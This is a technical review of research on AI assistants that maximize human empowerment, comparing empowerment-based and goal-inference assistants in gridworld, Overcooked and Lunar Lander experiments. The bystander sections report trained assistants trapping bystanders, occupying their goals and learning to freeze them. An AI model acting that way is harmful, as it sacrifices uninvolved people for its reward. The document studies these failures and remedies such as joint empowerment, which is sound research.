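The averages leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look faster than it was. In the centre, the version with every cell as a candidate averaged 2.27 steps, while the version with two candidates, one of them right, averaged 2.57. The first version had less information but appears faster, most likely because half of its trials, probably including many of the harder ones, are missing from its average.

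If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, the average for the long list rises to 501 steps in the centre and 104 in the corner, compared with 4.8 and 5.24 for empowerment. Those averages depend almost entirely on the arbitrary time limit, so the break-even point is more useful. Empowerment does better than goal inference with a long or wrong list once a failure counts as more than about 7 steps in the centre, or 13 or 14 in the corner. Empowerment is therefore the better choice in those conditions unless the penalty for giving up is very small.

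Speed can be compared fairly when goal inference had the short, correct list of goals, because both assistants then finished every trial. Empowerment took 20 per cent more steps than goal inference in the corner and 87 per cent more in the centre, where it took two and a half times as many as the oracle. The project page describes the slowdown as slight, which fits the corner result better than the centre one.

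### How strong the baseline was

One reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues quoted its description of the goal-inference method and asked exactly how the assistant updates its probabilities. The final paper and the thesis three years later give the same one-sentence description. The update method matters because the deadlock depends on how the assistant interprets a person standing still.

Some established update rules would indeed learn nothing from it. In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) infer which object a person is reaching for from how directly their hand moves towards it. For each goal, the rule adds the distance covered so far to the shortest remaining distance, then subtracts the shortest distance between the starting point and the goal. The result, D, is the length of the detour, and the goal's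 weight is e^(−D).

On the grid, two goals are each four steps from the person, and the assistant initially treats them as equally likely. After two steps, the person is two steps from the first goal but still four from the second. The detours are 0 and 2 steps, so the rule gives weights of 1 and 0.14, or probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. If the person now stops, the distances don't change, so the probabilities don't either, however long the person waits.

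A rule that treats waiting as an action would behave differently. Suppose that people with a clear path wait 5 per cent of the time, people whose goal is under a block wait 90 per cent of the time, and the assistant initially gives the blocked cell a 10 per cent chance of being the goal. After one wait, the weights under Bayes' rule are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the blocked cell and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for goals with a clear path, so the blocked cell's probability rises to 67 per cent. After a second wait it reaches 97 per cent, and the assistant would move the block.

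Goal inference cannot find a goal that is missing from its list, but it could reveal that something is wrong. If both candidate goals are in the open, the chance of five waits in a row is about one in three million under either. An assistant that checked how well its best explanation fitted the observed actions could abandon the list and use another method, such as empowerment.

The baseline's choice of moves is as unclear as its updates. Du and colleagues do not explain how it turns a set of probabilities into a decision about which block to move, and they did not test an assistant designed to hedge between possible goals. Such methods already existed. The robot built by Pellegrinelli and colleagues chooses the action with the lowest expected cost,

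Σ b(g) Q(g, a),

where b(g) is the probability of goal g and Q(g, a) is the cost of taking action a and then acting as well as possible if g is the person's goal.

In the block example, suppose the left cell has a 2 per cent chance of being the goal and the right cell has a 20 per cent chance. If covering the goal wastes 1,000 steps, moving the block left wastes an expected 20 steps and moving it right wastes an expected 200, so the hedging assistant moves it left. An assistant that considers only the most probable goal, at the top edge, has no reason to prefer either side.

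In a gift-wrapping test with 28 people, this robot caused fewer collisions and less idle time than one that waited for a confident prediction before acting. Du and colleagues cite the study but did not use its method as a baseline. It is uncertain how much the method would have helped, because the robot in the study had to keep away from the person's goal rather than clear a path to it. Its designers also assumed that people's movements do not depend on what the robot does, which is plainly false of someone surrounded by blocks. Hedging gives no protection to a goal with a probability of zero, so it could reduce the failures that occurred when the list of possible goals was long, but not those that occurred when the list left out the person's goal.

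### Where the test favours empowerment

The simulated person is unusually passive. A real person who found a block on their goal would probably point at it, complain, push against it or try from the other side, and the assistant could use any of these reactions as evidence. The simulated person stands still for the rest of the trial, which can be more than 990 steps.

Du and colleagues tested goal inference with goal lists that were too long or wrong, but they did not test the empowerment assistant when its own assumption was wrong. The assistant assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, which was always true in this grid. If the person used a wheelchair that could not fit through some of the gaps, the assistant would count cells the person could not reach and might open paths they could not use.

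Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's tasks, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The link is especially close in the gridworld because the goals are random. If the goal might be in any of 20 cells and the person can get to 12 of them, the person has a 60 per cent chance of being able to reach it. Opening up four more cells raises the chance to 80 per cent. An assistant that maximizes the number of reachable cells is therefore maximizing something very close to the success rate.

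People's goals are rarely spread so evenly. Someone may want a block left in place to keep a door shut, or may be heading for a narrow dead end with few options. Moving blocks to increase empowerment could then work against the person, while an assistant with a good estimate of the goal would leave the blocks where they are.

The same reviewer could not tell what part reinforcement learning plays in the gridworld experiment. On such a small grid, an assistant could compare the empowerment each possible move would lead to and choose the move with the most. The results are evidence that empowerment is useful for ranking arrangements of blocks, but they provide little evidence of how well an assistant can learn from it as a reward.

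### From blocks to piloting

The trial shows that an assistant using goal inference can make a mistake that also cuts off the evidence needed to correct it. The failure rates of 10 and 50 per cent are specific to these layouts, this passive person and this baseline, so they can't be used to estimate how often goal inference fails elsewhere. The perfect scores with the short list show that the method can work well even when the assistant starts out unsure which of two goals is right.

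The deadlock is also less likely in shared control, because a pilot trying to reach the right-hand pad will usually keep steering right. The copilot receives those commands even if it overrides them, so it still gets evidence of the pilot's goal after making a mistake. However, a goal missing from the list is as much of a problem for a copilot as for the assistant on the grid.

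## Later simulations with more obstacles and a shared kitchen

Du and colleagues reported results for grid layouts with two and four blocks. In 2024, Myers and colleagues reran the task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks to test whether AvE still helps with more obstacles. They compared AvE with the original goal-inference method, a method that infers the person's reward function, an assistant that acts at random, and their own method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR).

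With two blocks, AvE and ESR earned similar rewards, and AvE learned faster. On the more crowded grids, ESR earned much more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The two inference methods also failed on everything except the two-block version. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

In the original trials, AvE freed a person surrounded by four blocks every time, so it is surprising that a few more blocks made it do worse than random moves. Differences between the experiments may explain part of this. Du and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the person arrived within 1,000 steps, while Myers and colleagues compared the rewards earned over the course of training. Myers and colleagues also describe AvE as measuring the variance of random rollouts, which suggests that they used the variance proxy rather than the count of end states. A badly run baseline is less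 of a concern than usual, because Anca Dragan worked on both methods.

### Measuring the influence a person actually uses

ESR rewards the assistant for the person's effective empowerment, which is the average value of

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that step tends to be. When γ is 0.9, it is about ten steps ahead on average.

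Unlike the original definition, this one leaves out the maximization and measures the influence of a single action instead of a whole sequence. Because the sum covers all later steps, the assistant also gains by bringing the person to places where their actions will have more influence.

Suppose a person stands with a block on each side and tries to move up, down, left or right. The table shows the person's effective one-step empowerment, in bits, for three habits, alongside the original measure.

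| Open directions | Tries all four equally | Tries up 70% of the time, the others 10% each | Always tries up | Original empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up only | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| Left only | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 1.36 | 0 | 2 |

The original measure values opening a path upward and opening a path to the left equally, whatever the person does. Effective empowerment favours the upward path if the person usually tries to go up. Myers and colleagues write that their objective helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. The objective depends on behaviour that the person's goal has shaped, though it doesn't contain an estimate of that goal.

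The "always tries up" column shows the drawback. Freeing this person makes a great difference to them, but the assistant gets no reward at that step because a fully predictable action conveys no information. Effective empowerment requires some uncertainty about what the person will do. In a grid task, this uncertainty can come from goals that change between trials or from randomness in the person's choices. A pilot who always corrects a given tilt in the same way would provide little uncertainty.

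For the same reason, effective empowerment can be a poor estimate of the original quantity. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) list ESR among the methods that estimate the empowerment of the current way of acting, and warn that this value can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum.

### Two predictions and their difference

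To estimate effective empowerment, ESR trains two models to predict the future. Both receive the current state and the assistant's action, but only one also receives the person's action. If the person's action affects the future, the model that receives it should predict better.

The table's value of 0.81 bits is for a person who tries all four directions equally often when only the way up is open. When the person moves up, the model that is given the action assigns the cell above a probability of 1, and the other model assigns it ¼. Knowing the action makes this outcome four times as likely, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When the person pushes in any other direction, they stay where they are. The models assign this outcome probabilities of 1 and ¾, a ratio of 4/3, which is 0.42 bits. The average is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42 = 0.81 bits.

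When every direction is blocked, both models assign probability 1 to the person staying put, so the difference is zero. A single step can also score below zero if the action made what happened next less likely.

ESR uses contrastive learning because predicting the probability of every possible future state is impractical when a state is an image. Its networks turn each situation and each future state into a list of numbers, score how well the two lists match, and learn to score true pairs above mismatched ones.

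After enough training, a pair's score is the logarithm of how many times as likely that future state is after this situation as it is overall, plus a constant. Suppose the cell above accounts for 5 per cent of all recorded future states. The model given the action then scores it log₂(1 / 0.05) = 4.32, and the other model scores it log₂(0.25 / 0.05) = 2.32. The difference is again 2 bits, because the cell's overall frequency cancels out.

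The assistant's reward is this difference,

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)] · ψ(g),

where a_R and a_H are the actions of the assistant and the person, g is a future state, and φ, φ′ and ψ are the learned lists of numbers. Any leftover constant adds the same amount to every step, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best if all episodes have the same length.

ESR has a practical advantage over AvE because it learns from ordinary experience and needs no simulator that can restart from any state. But the assistant has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, and each training run took five to ten hours on a graphics processor.

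Myers and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Hiding the assistant's own action from the two models made learning worse, especially on the more crowded grids. An assistant that always chose the most empowering next move did far worse than one that planned ahead. This result bears on a question raised by a reviewer of AvE, who had asked what reinforcement learning adds to the grid task.

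### How an assistant can do worse than random

Myers and colleagues say that measuring the variance of random rollouts doesn't scale to complex environments. That explains why AvE might stop being useful, but an assistant with a meaningless reward should do about as well as a random one, and worse only if it systematically interferes.

One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that AvE packs the blocks into the places the person can't yet reach. On a 5 × 5 grid, a person in the centre has 13 cells within two steps, counting their own. An assistant that clears all 13 has to put the blocks in the other 12 cells, which are in the corners. With ten blocks, a goal in one of those 12 cells has an 83 per cent chance of being covered, compared with 17 per cent with two blocks.

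Ten blocks scattered at random would cover a given goal 42 per cent of the time, but a random assistant keeps moving the blocks, so a covered goal is eventually uncovered. AvE's objective favours leaving the blocks in place until the person comes close, and by then a crowded grid leaves little room to move them.

### What the reward theorem assumes

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does:

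E^(1/2) ≤ (β/e) J.

E is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward across the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is about 2.718. The *rationality coefficient* β describes how consistently the person chooses better actions. When β is zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best action.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. If β is 5 and effective empowerment is 0.25, the bound is 2.718 / 5 × √0.25 = 0.27. Doubling effective empowerment raises the bound to 0.38, but the reward could still fall, say from 0.8 to 0.5, since both values are above their bounds. The bound is also lower for people who act more consistently, who have a higher β. With β at 50, the bounds for the same two levels of empowerment are only 0.03 and 0.04.

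The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The person's choices follow the pattern that β describes, known as Boltzmann rationality.
- The person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states.
- Every state is reachable, given enough time.
- The horizon is long enough, which means that γ is close to 1.

Under the last assumption, the theorem concerns the distant future, when the physical effect of any single action has worn off. The action is still informative about that future because it is evidence of the person's goal, which keeps shaping what they do. In this limit, effective empowerment is only the information that the person's actions give about their goal. The grid experiments, however, used a discount of 0.9, so the next ten or twenty steps counted most.

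Landing a spacecraft breaks most of these assumptions. Pilots want the lander upright on the ground between the flags and have no use for most of its other possible states. After a crash, no other state is reachable. Treating the game's restart as part of the world would avoid this, but the copilot would then increase the pilot's influence across many flights, when the pilot needs help with the current one. A long horizon has the same problem because flights are short. Pilots with slow reactions also don't fit the Boltzmann pattern.

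The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, while a lander's position and speed vary continuously. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) covers both finite and continuous worlds, but for an agent acting for itself. Three of the team, including Myers, also worked on ESR. They prove that in a finite world with evenly spread goals, empowerment again sets a lower bound on the agent's ability to adapt to a new goal. In continuous worlds, empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit is arbitrarily small.

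If a pilot can land exactly on any of 1,000 spots that all lie within one centimetre, the choice among them is worth almost 10 bits, even though it makes no practical difference to the landing.

Ji and colleagues similarly prove that when goals are not spread evenly, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the agent gains almost nothing, even with a finite number of states. Where their guarantee does hold, empowerment still doesn't rank states correctly. In one example, a state with two reliable outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, although the second is better for adapting to new goals.

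*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to their goals, even if another interface would let them reach every goal they might have. For example, a control panel with 64 colours of cabin light offers 6 bits of empowerment, while a reliable choice between two landing pads offers 1 bit.

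These results mean that the evidence for using ESR in piloting would have to come from experiments, though they don't imply that it would fail there.

### The shared kitchen

The second set of experiments used Overcooked, a cooperative video game. The assistant controls one chef and the person controls the other in a shared workspace. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes a version in which the two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn the same reward.

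Myers and colleagues gave the assistants an image-like description of the kitchen. Their table has average scores for three layouts, with the uncertainty of each average where they report it:

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
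| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout. It beat the random assistant by 21 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages, 40 per cent in Coordination Ring and 32 per cent in Cramped Room. The lead in Coordination Ring was only 2.4 points and comes from five training runs, compared with 15 in Cramped Room.

These gains are hard to interpret because the table has no score for a person cooking alone. A chef who wanders at random gets in the way, especially in a small kitchen, so although ESR did better than a random partner, it might still be worse than no partner at all.

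In Coordination Ring, where the two chefs work around a ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in an empty pot and then add one of its own, even though another pot was nearly full. An assistant optimising only for the next soup would probably have finished that one first. ESR's objective favours following the person's lead because this makes the person's choice of pot matter more.

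Myers and colleagues write that AvE performs no better than a random assistant. This is fair for Coordination Ring, where the difference is well within the uncertainty, but AvE scored 38 per cent less than the random assistant in Asymmetric Advantages and 93 per cent less in Cramped Room. Myers and colleagues don't explain why it did so badly there.

Interference is the most likely explanation. In Cramped Room, the person has to carry ingredients and dishes through a narrow space. A random assistant that blocks it will soon move on, but an assistant that keeps standing there can block it for the whole game. Reward inference also did much worse than random in this layout and about as well as random in the other two, as one would expect if any assistant that consistently makes the wrong move does more harm in tight spaces.

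It is less clear why AvE would learn such a habit. Part of the reason may be that random rollouts almost never include cooking. A chef has six actions to choose from, so if putting an onion in the pot takes five particular actions in a row, random play will do it about once in 7,776 attempts. With so little cooking in the rollouts, AvE has no basis for valuing access to the pot more than access to an empty corner. ESR learns from what the person actually does, so the pot appears in many of the futures it learns from.

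A kitchen also suits ESR better than a grid with random goals does, because the person returns to the same onions, pots and dishes in every game. This gives the models a stable pattern to learn.

### Simulated people and later tests with real ones

All the people in these experiments were simulated. The simulated player in Overcooked was trained by *behavioural cloning*, learning to copy recorded play. Real players would probably go round an assistant that was in their way, wait for it to move or switch to a different job. The simulated player may have no suitable reaction if the recordings contain nothing similar. AvE may therefore score higher than 5.13 with real people, and ESR's lead could shrink or grow. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulated ones.

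The choice of program used to simulate the person can make a large difference. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a building game with eight different models of human behaviour, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants did worst when they had trained with models that treated people as rational or Boltzmann-rational, as the reward theorem does. These assistants did not use empowerment, but the result is a reason not to rely on tests with a single simulated person. The paper also compared every score with that of the simulated person building alone, a comparison missing from the kitchen results.

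No independent group seems to have repeated the grid or kitchen experiments since 2024, or tried ESR with real people in either task. In later grid experiments, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also rewards an assistant for effective empowerment, but the people are again simulated.

The closest test with real people was in programming, and involved some of the same researchers. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code only as long as the next part is easy to predict, so that the assistant writes the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

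Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more than the ordinary one. The reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.03. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they accepted. Only 11 of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

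The empowerment assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the ordinary one made 333, averaging 82. People may simply have preferred fewer, shorter suggestions. In tests with a simulated programmer, limiting the ordinary assistant to ten tokens (short pieces of text) brought its acceptance rate close to that of the empowerment assistant for two of the three language models. But the resulting programs worked less often, so stopping at the right point may have benefits beyond brevity.

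This study is evidence that people can like an assistant designed around effective empowerment. It provides little evidence about ESR, because it used neither the two contrastive models nor reinforcement learning, and because a programmer has time to read and reject a suggestion, while a pilot has no time to review a change the copilot has already made to a command.

Testing ESR with real people in Overcooked would be fairly cheap. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people online to play with AI partners trained by other methods. Each person played six games in about half an hour and received 11 dollars, or roughly 800 dollars in total. After every game, the players rated how often their partner had got in the way and how frustrating it was. Asking players the same questions about AvE and ESR would help show whether the scores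 in Cramped Room reflect the assistants or the program that stood in for the person.

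## Gridworld tests with a bystander present

The assistants on the grid and in the kitchen each worked with the only person there, but in a home or a hospital, other people will often be nearby. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how these people are affected when an assistant increases one person's influence. The paper was posted in November 2025. A July 2026 revision, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a comparison with goal inference.

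### A second person on the grid

The revised experiments use 5 × 5 grids based on the block-moving task of Du and colleagues. The *user* is the person the assistant learns to help. The *bystander* moves around the same grid and has their own goal, which is not part of the assistant's reward. The two people do not compete. In the first version of the paper, each earned a reward for reaching their own goal, regardless of what the other did, and both could stand on the same goal cell.

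Both people are programs that first learn to reach their goals while the assistant acts at random. Their policies then stay fixed while the assistant learns.

The assistant's reward is an estimate of the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, meaning how much influence the user has, given how they actually act. The assistant doesn't know how the user behaves, so the estimate assumes random moves. On an empty grid, a person starting from the centre can reach 21 of the 25 cells within three steps, and a person starting from a corner can reach 10.

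*Bystander disempowerment* is the fall in the bystander's effective empowerment compared with its value when the assistant acts at random:

disempowerment = E_bystander(random assistant) − E_bystander(trained assistant).

Suppose the bystander stands in a niche with one exit and tries all four directions equally often. Their one-step effective empowerment is 0.81 bits when the exit is clear and zero when a block fills it. If a random assistant leaves the exit clear 80 per cent of the time, the bystander averages 0.65 bits. If the trained assistant leaves it clear only 10 per cent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. The disempowerment is the difference, 0.57 bits.

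The disempowerment measure uses a random assistant as its baseline, so it counts a failure to help as well as active harm. Suppose the bystander starts with a block in the way, and a random assistant happens to clear it half the time, raising the bystander's empowerment by an average of 0.41 bits. A trained assistant that frees the user but never touches the bystander's block scores 0.41 bits of disempowerment, although the bystander is no worse off than at the start.

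### How often the bystander lost influence

Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four sets of abilities and tested each on 100 layouts. An assistant that pushes or pulls blocks has a body that takes up a cell and can get in people's way, while one that moves blocks from a distance has no body. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
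|---|---|---|
| Push and pull neighbouring blocks | 43% | 49% |
| Only push neighbouring blocks | 56% | 61% |
| Move any block from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the assistants with a body, the two methods differ by 6 and 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 layouts each. For the assistants without a body, the differences of 27 and 69 points are statistically significant (p < 0.001 in a two-proportion test). Empowerment therefore harmed bystanders less often than goal inference when the assistant acted from a distance, and about as often when it had a body. The table shows how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost.

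An assistant that can only push cannot undo a bad move by pulling the block back, which may be why its rates are the highest for an assistant with a body, but the gap between 43 and 56 per cent is too small to be sure. On a hand-designed grid in the first version, though, removing the ability to pull made the assistant help the user less and harm the bystander about as much.

The first version reported a far higher rate. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations of one grid with a narrow hallway, which differed in the positions of the goal and of a key that each person had to collect first. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing a block into the way. The first version also used a different criterion, a rise in the user's empowerment together with a fall in the bystander's during training, so the rates aren't directly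 comparable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on the layout and requires a bottleneck.

The choice of estimator made less difference. The first version compared four estimators on four example grids: the sampled estimate of effective empowerment, the AvE variance proxy, a count of reachable states, and the entropy of those states. An assistant trained with any of these estimators significantly disempowered the bystander on every grid.

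### Ways of getting in the way

In some layouts, the assistant ended up standing on the bystander's goal. An assistant with a body takes up space, and its reward encourages it to keep clear only of the user.

The loss in bits can understate the harm to a bystander. If someone can reach 21 cells and the assistant occupies one at the edge of their reach, the original measure of empowerment falls only from 4.39 to 4.32 bits, even if that cell is the only one the person wants. In simulations of small random worlds, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* found that scores for influence and for goal attainment were correlated, but the same state scored best on both only about half the time. In at least the first version of the bystander tests, bystanders lost reward as well as influence.

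Assistants also created bottlenecks. In the hallway grid, the user starts in a corner behind the assistant and its block. The assistant pushes the block to the right, which frees the user but traps the bystander in the hallway. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much and earned the same reward, so the assistant has no incentive to choose the harmless move, or to pull the block back once it is in the hallway.

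In other tests, the bystander started out trapped and the assistant left them there. The result in these tests depends on the comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes opens a way out by accident.

The most direct interference was freezing the bystander, which stopped them from moving for four steps in the first version. A freeze that long leaves the bystander with no influence over a three-step horizon.

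### Why the empowerment assistant had little reason to freeze anyone

Giving the assistant the ability to freeze raised the rate of disempowerment from 58 to 96 per cent under goal inference but left it about the same under empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the empowerment estimate models the bystander as moving at random.

Suppose the user needs to pass through a doorway and the bystander is two cells away from it. A bystander heading for the doorway will reach it in two steps, so an assistant working towards the user's goal gains by freezing them first. A bystander who picks one of four directions at random at each step has only a 1 in 16 chance of being there after two steps, so freezing them gains almost nothing. Freezing a random mover who is already in the doorway makes things worse for the user, because the bystander would probably have stepped out soon.

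The bystander is protected because the assistant mistakenly believes that the bystander has no goal. A more accurate model could give the assistant a reason to freeze people.

The protection also does not always hold. On one hand-designed grid in the first version, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander more and more often, possibly because a reinforcement learner also learns from what happens later in each trial. If the real bystander keeps walking into the user's path, the user's estimated empowerment drops each time, and the assistant can learn that freezing the bystander prevents the drop.

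The baseline may also favor the empowerment assistant. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's empowerment in the baseline. An assistant that never freezes anyone then looks better than it would against a baseline without freezing.

### Rewarding influence for both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues call this *joint empowerment* and add the two estimates with equal weight:

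R = E_user + E_bystander.

They tested it on the 106 hallway layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment rose during training and ended 2.08 per cent above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, it ended 0.59 per cent below that level, but the difference was not significant. The bystander also earned significantly more reward than with the original assistant.

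The remedy significantly reduced the user's reward. In the hallway grid, the user still did better than with a random assistant, so some of the assistant's help remained.

Weighting the user's and bystander's empowerment equally can make an assistant leave the user trapped. Suppose the user has 0 bits and the bystander has 3, and the only way to give the user 1 bit would take 1.5 from the bystander. The total would fall from 3 to 2.5 bits, so the assistant would not free the user. If the bystander's empowerment counted for only a tenth as much, the total would rise from 0.3 to 1.15, and the assistant would free the user. Even a small weight on the bystander's empowerment would also have broken the tie in the hallway, where stepping aside helped the user just as much as pushing the block.

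A smaller weight gives the bystander less protection when their interests and the user's really do conflict. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives most protection to whoever has least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

I is each person's power, and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the total penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, freeing the user in the example raises P from −0.17 to 0.23, so this assistant would do it. But if both people have 1 bit, no gain for the user, however large, makes up for taking away the bystander's last bit. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains for three other people would not make up for that loss.

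Heitzig and Potham measure power by how reliably a person could attain each of a wide range of goals, rather than by mutual information. They derive the formula from axioms and have not tested it in trials. Their assistant would also need a model of how everyone present behaves. The sum used in the grid tests has a similar weakness, since it requires knowing what each bystander can do.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which Yang and colleagues credit for the idea of "joint empowerment", uses the term differently, to mean the influence of everyone's combined actions on the next state. Suppose two people each have a switch, and a lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If each sets their switch at random, neither can affect the chance that the lamp is on, so their individual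 influences add up to zero. Together they control the lamp completely, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. An assistant that maximized joint empowerment in this sense could leave each person dependent on the other.

### Piloting among other people

The machine a copilot helps to steer can block a doorway, even though the copilot can't push blocks or freeze passers-by. The pilot of a powered wheelchair has more options at a junction of two corridors than beside a wall, just as a person on a grid has more in the centre than in a corner. A copilot rewarded only for the pilot's empowerment might therefore favour the spot where the wheelchair most obstructs other people. The risk is smaller for a drone in open air, where there are few bottlenecks.

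The grid percentages can't predict how often this would happen. The grid assistants work in a shared workspace, and their users can't steer them. The bystanders learned to move around an assistant that acted at random and, unlike real people, couldn't adapt to one that kept blocking them.

People who adapt can also be easier to exploit. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) simulates a robot crossing a space where five people try to avoid collisions. A robot trained without an empowerment term learned that people would get out of its way. It took an average of 10.6 seconds to reach its destination. The people took 10.7 seconds to reach theirs, compared with 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot and so didn't react to it.

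A second robot was rewarded for the empowerment of the people around it as well as for reaching its own destination. People again averaged 9.1 seconds, and the robot took 10.9 seconds, about 3 per cent longer than the other robot. It sometimes waited to let people pass. Protecting bystanders reduced performance much less here than in the hallway grids, probably because a robot in an open space can wait briefly or go round, while a trapped user and a bystander may need the same cell.

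Van der Heiden and colleagues also had 30 people each control one of the simulated pedestrians and rate the robots' social behaviour from 1 to 10. The robot that accounted for their empowerment scored highest. The study put real people in the bystander's position, but only in brief simulated encounters with robots that had no pilot.

A human pilot can see bystanders and steer away from them, which gives them some protection that the gridworld tests leave out. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022) drove a standing wheelchair through street markets in Lausanne to compare two autonomous controllers with shared control, in which a person chose the direction and software helped to avoid obstacles. The wheelchair kept a significantly greater minimum distance from pedestrians under shared control. The software did not use empowerment,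 so it is unknown whether an empowerment-based copilot would preserve this advantage or override the pilot's detours. A trial of such a copilot could use the same measures, including collisions, distance to the nearest pedestrian and crowd density, without estimating any pedestrian's empowerment.

Users can also lose the assistance if it harms bystanders. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, as saying that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier.

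## Lunar lander with simulated pilots

Lunar Lander tests shared control, so the copilot can help only by changing the pilot's commands. Du and colleagues expected the empowerment bonus to be especially useful here, because a stable lander is easier to control. They first tested this with simulated pilots.

### The game and the copilot

At the start of each flight, the game picks a random landing site and marks it with two flags. The pilot has up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, to land there. A flight fails if the lander crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time.

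The copilot receives the lander's position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation, whether each leg is touching the ground, and the pilot's last 20 commands, which cover 0.4 seconds. The copilot that Reddy and colleagues had built for the same game received only the pilot's current command. They found that this worked better for their tasks than a design with memory, although they thought inferring a person's intent would generally require memory.

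The copilot is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates a value for each of the six commands. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the copilot sends command a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. For example, if the network estimates a command's value at 40, the copilot might send it, receive a reward of −1, and reach a state where the best command has an estimated value of 50. If future rewards count for 1 per cent less with each step, the target for the first estimate is −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5. Training then moves the estimate from 40 towards this target.

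In AvE, the reward at each step includes the variance bonus, so the value of each command also reflects the bonus it is likely to bring later. Du and colleagues compute each bonus from ten simulated flights but do not state how long the flights last, so it is unclear how far ahead this copilot measured influence.

Reddy and colleagues also penalized speed and tilt at every step, because both are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. Du and colleagues built on this set-up. If they kept the penalties, both copilots they compared had a reason to fly steadily even without the bonus.

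### When the copilot changes a command

Du and colleagues used the control-sharing rule of Reddy and colleagues, which sends the acceptable command closest to the pilot's. To decide which commands are acceptable, the copilot first subtracts the value of the worst command from all six values, which gives Q′. It then allows every command that satisfies

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*),

where a* is the best command and α, between 0 and 1, is the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. Closeness is the number of settings, main engine and steering, on which two commands agree.

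Suppose the lander is falling too fast, and the pilot steers left with the main engine off. The values in the table are invented.

| Command | Value Q | Q′ | Settings that match the pilot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine on, steer left | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Engine on, no steering | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Engine on, steer right | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Engine off, steer left (the pilot's command) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Engine off, no steering | 5 | 3 | 1 |
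| Engine off, steer right | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.5, a command needs a Q′ of at least 5, so only the three commands that fire the engine are allowed. The copilot picks the one that also steers left, which slows the fall and keeps the pilot's direction. With α at 0.9, the cut-off is 1 and the pilot's command goes through unchanged. With α at zero, the copilot always sends the best command, whatever the pilot does.

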